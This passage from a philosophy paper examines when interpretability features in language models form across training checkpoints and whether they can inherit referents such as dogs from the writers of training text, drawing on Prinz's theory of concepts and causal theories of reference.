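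Stecher and colleagues use a third method. They train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and then pair up features that are active on the same text tokens in a sample of 20,000. Two features count as the same if their activity has a correlation r of at least 0.5, and a chain of such matches from one checkpoint to the next forms a lineage. If we treat features as simply on or off, and if they are on for only a small part of the sample, then

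r ≈ n₁₂ / √(n₁n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of text tokens that activate the feature at the two checkpoints, and n₁₂ is the number that activate it at both. We can apply this to the dog feature by supposing that the sample contains 20 occurrences of "dog", four of them in "hot dog", and 84 mentions of dogs in other words.

| Checkpoints compared | Active at the earlier one | Active at the later one | Active at both | r |
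|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 500 and update 5,000 | 20 | 45 | 18 | 0.60 |
| Update 5,000 and finished model | 45 | 100 | 43 | 0.64 |
| Update 500 and finished model | 20 | 100 | 16 | 0.36 |

With all three checkpoints, both links pass the matching rule, so there is one feature that began at the token level. Without the middle checkpoint, the match fails, and the same rule implies that one feature disappeared and another formed. The model's training is identical in both cases, so the date assigned to the feature's formation depends on which checkpoints somebody saved. Stecher and colleagues would not have counted the early feature, because they ignore any feature that is active on fewer than 100 of the 20,000 text tokens.

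They call a feature's pattern of activity its function, citing the philosopher Nicholas Shea among others. Philosophers more often use "function" for what something is for, which would include its effect on the rest of the system. One experiment tested this effect by giving the long-lasting features in the finished model their directions from update 1,000. In the smaller model, this raised the average prediction penalty by 0.96, slightly more than the 0.90 from switching the features off.

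The rest of the model had also changed in the meantime, so the early features could fail in the later model even if they had worked well in the earlier one. Their failure doesn't show that they were different features.

None of the three methods settles which changes Prinz should count as transformations. Under the narrower rule, a new concept arises only when the old referent stops activating the old concept. Researchers could test for this directly by running sentences about hot dogs, sleeping dogs and spaniels through every checkpoint and recording when each response appears or disappears. They would not need to decide first how many features that history contains.

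### Does it matter exactly when a feature begins?

Artiga objected that Sally's concept would have to change its reference at one particular crocodile, even though nothing important happened there. The problem seems worse in training, since Xu and colleagues found that most features form gradually, over thousands of updates that each change the response only slightly. Ge and colleagues found that some features appear abruptly and others build up slowly, so at most some features have a sharp boundary.

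Researchers do draw boundaries when they measure how long features last. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present at a checkpoint if the length of its direction is above 0.3. But as *Learning to Read Out* points out for its own crosscoder, we can multiply all of a feature's lengths by the same factor without making the fit worse. Only the shape of the rise and fall is informative, so a cut-off makes sense only as a share of the feature's peak. Suppose the lengths for our dog feature at updates 1,000 to 5,000 are 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.80 and 1.00 of its peak. The feature starts at update 2,000 if the cut-off is 0.2, at update 3,000 if it is 0.3, and at update 4,000 if it is 0.5.

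The choice of test matters as well as the cut-off. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) found that, across seven models and at the same setting, preserving a model's predictions took substantially fewer concepts than rebuilding its activity. A feature might therefore be part of the model's activity for some time before the predictions depend on it, and the two tests would then give it different dates of origin.

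A less arbitrary boundary would be a point where the model's behaviour changes in kind. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives such a point mathematically. Imagine fitting several cluster centres to a network's internal activity, with a number β that sets how tight the clusters are (their variance is 1/β). If β is small, the clusters are so wide that the centres can all sit together at the average, and the activity has no useful divisions. This arrangement becomes unstable when β exceeds

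β_c = 1/λ

where λ is the variance of the activity along the direction in which it varies most. If λ is 4, for instance, β_c is 0.25. At β = 0.2 a small push apart dies away and the centres return to the average, while at β = 0.3 it grows and they separate.

Crossing β_c would answer part of Artiga's objection, because losing stability is a real change and not just one more crocodile. But the crossing marks when the activity first divides into clusters, which is not the same as when it acquires a cluster for dogs. The visible change can also come much later. In small networks learning modular arithmetic, Yang found that the crossing came within about 40 training steps, but the activity took thousands more to reorganise. We would still have to choose whether the crossing or the reorganisation counts as the beginning.

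Yang's experiment on a language model also concerns a different kind of training, that of an autoencoder. Yang trained it on a Pythia model with frozen weights and scored how closely each feature kept to a single part of speech, such as nouns. The features that scored in the top tenth after 5% of the autoencoder's training finished with an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for chance. Because the language model didn't change, these scores show how the autoencoder's features developed. They are a reason to check, when a feature seems to first appear in a model, that the change isn't in the autoencoder instead.

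Prinz has a better reply than a threshold, which is that his theory needs only the kinds of passages that were a feature's incipient causes. Where the boundary falls matters for Sally because alligators lie on one side of it and crocodiles on the other. With shuffled text, the passages just before any proposed boundary are of the same kinds as those just after it. Whether our dog feature began at update 2,000 or update 4,000, the passages that formed it included mentions of dogs in many different words. An exact date would only identify which individual passages were its incipient causes.

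This reply works only within the period when the broad response is forming. Someone who dates the beginning to update 500, when only the word "dog" activated the feature, is choosing a different response as the start, and that choice still matters even if the text is shuffled.

### Features with no token-level past

So far the dog feature has had a definite early meaning. Many features don't, such as those that form out of noise, a process Xu and colleagues call *grouping*. Before a dog feature forms this way, its direction might be active on a recipe, a football score and part of a software licence. There is no kind for it to be about, so the feature has no earlier referent that would have to be transformed.

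Its incipient causes are the passages that drew the responses together. These could have included passages about spaniels, leads and barking from the start, in which case the feature was never about the word "dog" alone. The feature could also have formed around the word and widened later, like the one in the table. We can't tell which from the noise before it formed.

The evidence on how often finished features descend from early token detectors is hard to interpret. Stecher and colleagues report that 37 of the 51 long-lasting features in the smaller model were present by update 1,000, and conclude that the model's basic structure is largely settled by then. This result is partly due to their definition of a long-lasting feature, which has to be stable at four or more of six checkpoints (updates 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). A feature that forms after update 40,000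 therefore can't qualify. When they require stability at all six, every remaining feature necessarily dates from update 1,000.

Many of these features also respond to very general things, such as word endings, damaged characters and sentence openers like "However". Broader features seem more likely to last. In the smaller model, Stecher and colleagues could trace 43% of the quarter of features with the broadest activity at update 1,000 to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. A feature that responds to "dog" is about as narrow as a feature can be, which suggests that few finished dog features are early word detectors that persisted. But a detector that widened quickly between updates 1,000 and 10,000 might not be matched to its later form, and would then appear in these figures as one feature that disappeared and another that formed.

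## Can a feature inherit its referent from the people who wrote the training text?

A mention of a dog is a piece of text, so a feature about mentions of dogs isn't yet about dogs. But people learn from text too. A woman who has never seen an okapi can read one paragraph about okapis and wonder what they eat. It would be strange to say she is wondering about the paragraph, even though it led her to form the concept.

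Prinz avoids this result with a rule for deferential concepts, on page 252 of *Furnishing the Mind*. When someone acquires a concept from a picture or a description, the concept takes the content of that picture or description. If the writer of the paragraph had seen okapis, the content passes along a short chain:

ref(reader's concept) = ref(paragraph) = ref(writer's concept) = okapis

Prinz's two conditions explain the last step, since okapis caused the writer's concept to form and would activate it. If the writer had only read about okapis, the chain would be longer, but it would still have to end with someone who had encountered one. So although the rule explains one thing's content by another's, it isn't circular. It also gives Prinz a new answer to Artiga's worry that his concept BUTTERFLY might have come from a puppet. A butterfly puppet represents butterflies, so the concept would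 have been about the insects from the start.

A deferential concept also has to covary with its referent, which is difficult for someone who can't tell an elm from a beech. In note 6 to chapter 7, Prinz remarks that people can track a kind through their community's use of a word. For example, elms lead botanists to say "elm", and hearing the word activates ELM in people who wouldn't recognize the tree.

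The argument for extending the deferential rule to language models is that many of the people who wrote the training text had met dogs, and the rest had learned the word from people who had. The way training works gave us no reason to prefer dogs to the word as the feature's first cause, but under this rule that may not matter, because the word can be the first cause and still pass on its referent, as the paragraph did.

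### Do a language model's words refer?

Philosophers have mostly discussed inheritance for the words that models produce. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine Luke, who texts the same sentence to a friend. All he has read about Peano is a one-sentence article making this claim, which is false because it was Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has still said something false about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

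Luke has no experience of Peano, so experience can't explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by saying that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same article receives a word with the same history, so its lack of contact with Peano is no more of an obstacle than Luke's. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, which they regard as the central question.

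They also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would presumably accept that his words refer. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require the senses, but weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human brain and wants things, and a critic may think his words refer for those reasons.

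Izzy is a closer match for a text-only model than an ordinary reader is. The woman who reads about okapis can build on her knowledge of what stripes and animals look like, but a text-only model has no such knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, recall Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone who tries to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. This is a serious objection to the claim that the learner would understand Chinese. It is a less serious objection to Prinz's rule, which requires that somebody in the chain, not necessarily the learner, has met the thing.

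In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history can't determine what it refers to. Historical links can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ on Earth, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was present every time anyone used the word for water. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a related worry that history alone gives too thin an account of reference.

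Ostertag's objection is the qua problem again, and it works against a purely historical theory. But Prinz can reply that oxygen in general doesn't activate WATER. A diver's tank or a lungful of air contains plenty of oxygen but doesn't activate the concept. We can give the same reply for features if we let kinds of things covary with a feature through what people write about them.

### From words to features

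Even if a model's words refer, its features may not, because words can have a meaning that their speaker doesn't grasp. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green argues that someone who knows a little Swahili grammar but no vocabulary can utter "Mbwa anabweka", and the words still mean that the dog barks. Following J. L. Austin, Green calls this a *phatic act*, which requires sensitivity to grammar but no grasp of meaning. Models have that sensitivity, so Green concludes that their words keep their ordinary meaning. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, similarly holds that a model's words get their meaning entirely from the language it uses.

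These arguments depend on "mbwa" and "dog" being words in public languages, whereas a direction in a model's activity isn't part of any language, and no community has a convention for using it. Green and Pepp could both be right about the word "dog" in a model's output even if nothing inside the model referred to dogs.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models' outputs are meaningless because models lack the intentions that help to determine what words mean. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen the flying animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" means here.

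A feature doesn't have the same ambiguity. Training narrowed the "firm" feature until it responded only to companies, and it could also produce a feature that responds to bats in caves but not to cricket bats. No intention is needed to choose between the two senses, because the feature responds to only one of them. The argument from ambiguity therefore gives no reason to deny that the feature refers to the animals, though this doesn't show that it does.

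Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss internal states directly. In a summary of their view, they require that a state carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and that it have a suitable history of selection. The original paper gives particular weight to models that engineers have trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Such training is a sensible place to look for a connection with the world, because a rater who knows about dogs will presumably give a low score to the claim that dogs lay eggs. The training then depends on what dogs are like and not just on which token comes next.

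Under Prinz's condition, however, these ratings usually come too late. Engineers add them after the model has learned to predict text, when it probably already has a dog feature. Ratings could be a first cause only of features that form or are transformed during this later stage.

### Does inheritance need an intention?

In an example of Kripke's, someone hears the name "Napoleon", likes it and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name came to her through a chain that goes back to the emperor, but she uses it to refer to the aardvark. Kripke therefore requires that people who learn a name intend to use it with the same reference as those they heard it from. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but has doubts about both possibilities.

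Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions and argues that the purpose of Kripke's requirement is to make sure that a learner continues the existing practice. People have to intend to continue it because they can do otherwise. Engineers build models to apply words as the training text does, so the design makes sure that the practice continues without an intention. Koch adds that even people need the intention only when they first learn a name. After that, it is enough that they don't decide to use the name differently.

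*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training doesn't connect a model with what writers referred to. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, a count that doesn't depend on what Kant or Ayer meant. It proposes instead that a model's words get their meaning from the purposes of its designers, much as a thermostat displays a true temperature because somebody built it to do so.

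The comparison with counting is unfair in one respect, because a model's features preserve differences between a book about dogs and a book about duty that a count of "and" doesn't. But the proposal about designers wouldn't help with features even if it were right about words. Engineers want a model to give good answers, but they don't design a dog feature and normally don't know it's there until someone looks.

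Koch's argument adapts better to features, because we can describe the mechanism without mentioning anyone's purposes. If a dog feature began to respond to passages about tables during training, the model would predict words about barking in the wrong places, and later updates would tend to weaken that response. Training therefore keeps the feature close to the writers' use of words, at least where this affects prediction. Koch replies to Green in a similar way in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, arguing that models can continue a practice by means quite unlike human psychology.

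Prinz's rule doesn't mention an intention, and this seems right for people. A toddler who learns about elephants from a picture book doesn't intend to defer to the illustrator. For words, though, Mandelkern and Linzen find it plausible that a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use them as the community does. They think that even a child who can't yet talk about reference can meet this requirement. They leave open whether models can meet it, and warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

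But Prinz's rule needs some restriction. Suppose a typographer looks at the paragraph about okapis and forms a concept of its typeface. She acquired her concept from the same description as the other reader, yet it doesn't refer to okapis. So we have to distinguish between learning *from* a representation, which passes on its content, and learning *about* the representation. We might do this for people by appealing to what interested them, but for a feature we can look at what activates it. The typographer's concept would activate on a recipe in the same typeface, while the reader's would activate on a description of okapis in any typeface.

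By this test, a feature for line breaks is like the typographer's concept, and a feature that responds to spaniels and "chien", but not to hot dogs, is more like the reader's. A third possibility is that the second feature is like the concept that a bookseller who shelves books about dogs may have of those books. That concept would become active on text about dogs, however it is worded, but it refers to the books rather than to dogs.

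A feature that also responds to photographs of dogs is less likely to resemble the bookseller's concept. For a text-only model, Papineau's idea that concepts have slots for information helps somewhat. A concept of dog books has a slot for the number of pages, while a concept of dogs has slots for diet and temperament. If the dog feature mainly makes a model expect barking and leashes rather than chapters and prices, it handles the sort of information a concept of dogs would. This test is suggestive but not decisive, because the model still expresses all these expectations as predictions about words.

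### Which writer's referent does it inherit?

The woman with the okapi paragraph has one obvious source, but a dog feature forms from an enormous number of passages, whose writers used "dog" to refer to dogs, "spaniel" to refer to spaniels and "lead" to refer to a strap. If the feature inherits all of these referents, it is about a strange mixture of things. Prinz allows the concept JADE to refer to both jadeite and nephrite, but there the community used one word for both.

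The covariance condition removes much of the mixture. Let R contain the kinds that the writers referred to in the passages that formed the feature, and let V contain the kinds that activate it when people write about them:

R = {dogs, spaniels, leads, postmen}

V = {dogs, spaniels}

A passage about a postman with no dog nearby doesn't activate the feature, so postmen are not in V. Artiga's improved test selects dogs from the two remaining candidates, because dogs that aren't spaniels still activate the feature. The feature inherits its referent from writers who used different words, but it doesn't inherit everything they referred to.

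This works because a single kind includes most of what activates the feature. If a feature responded equally to dogs, prams and tax returns, no single kind would cover them, so the feature would have no single referent to inherit. Some features that researchers dismiss as noise may be like this.

Different communities can also use one word for different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example is "boot", which in Britain can mean the storage space of a car but in Canada means footwear. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model trained on text from many communities might have a great deal of indeterminate reference, and add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale. A reader who learned "football" from both English and American novels without noticing the difference might well have a single confused concept. If the model forms a separate feature for each sport, it avoids this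 reader's confusion.

Inherited information may also be partly wrong. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) think that philosophers have tied theories of reference too closely to human beings, and they try to adapt these theories to machines. In the chapter on names, they consider a credit-rating system whose network contains some information that is not true of the person an output seems to be about. They suggest that Kripke's theory may not handle this case well and look to an account based on mental files instead.

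Gareth Evans's version of the causal theory, which Koch also discusses, handles such cases well. Evans held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information people associate with it. On this view, if most of the information behind a dog feature comes from dogs, the feature refers to dogs even if a few writers mistook foxes for dogs. This suits features, which form from many small contributions. But Evans's theory includes all the information, whenever it arrived, so it gives up the special role that Prinz gives to first causes.

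### What can a fragment pass on?

Inheritance also requires the chain to start with something that has a referent. The early "-ans" detector responds to a fragment that doesn't refer to anything. The final "s" in "vans" marks a plural, but no writer uses "-ans" to refer to a class of objects. On Prinz's rule, a feature that forms around such a fragment has no referent to inherit, even if the writers had seen many vans and met many Americans.

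To inherit a referent, a feature must be sensitive to how writers use a word, not just respond to the whole word. A feature that responds to "dog" in "my dog is asleep", "hot dog" and "dog-eared" alike is still responding to a string of letters, as the "-ans" detector does. Writers sometimes use this string to refer to dogs, but that doesn't make the feature a concept of dogs, any more than the typographer's interest in the letters would.

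Similarly, a child can recognise the sound or spelling of "okapi" before she knows that it names an animal. At that stage she has a concept of a sound or a string of letters. When she learns what the word means, she forms another concept, which can inherit the word's referent, and she keeps the first for spelling and rhyming. In a model, however, the same direction may respond first to the string "dog" and later to mentions of dogs. It could begin to inherit the referent only during that change, as "spaniel" and "it barked" come to activate it as well as "dog", and "hot dog" stops activating it.
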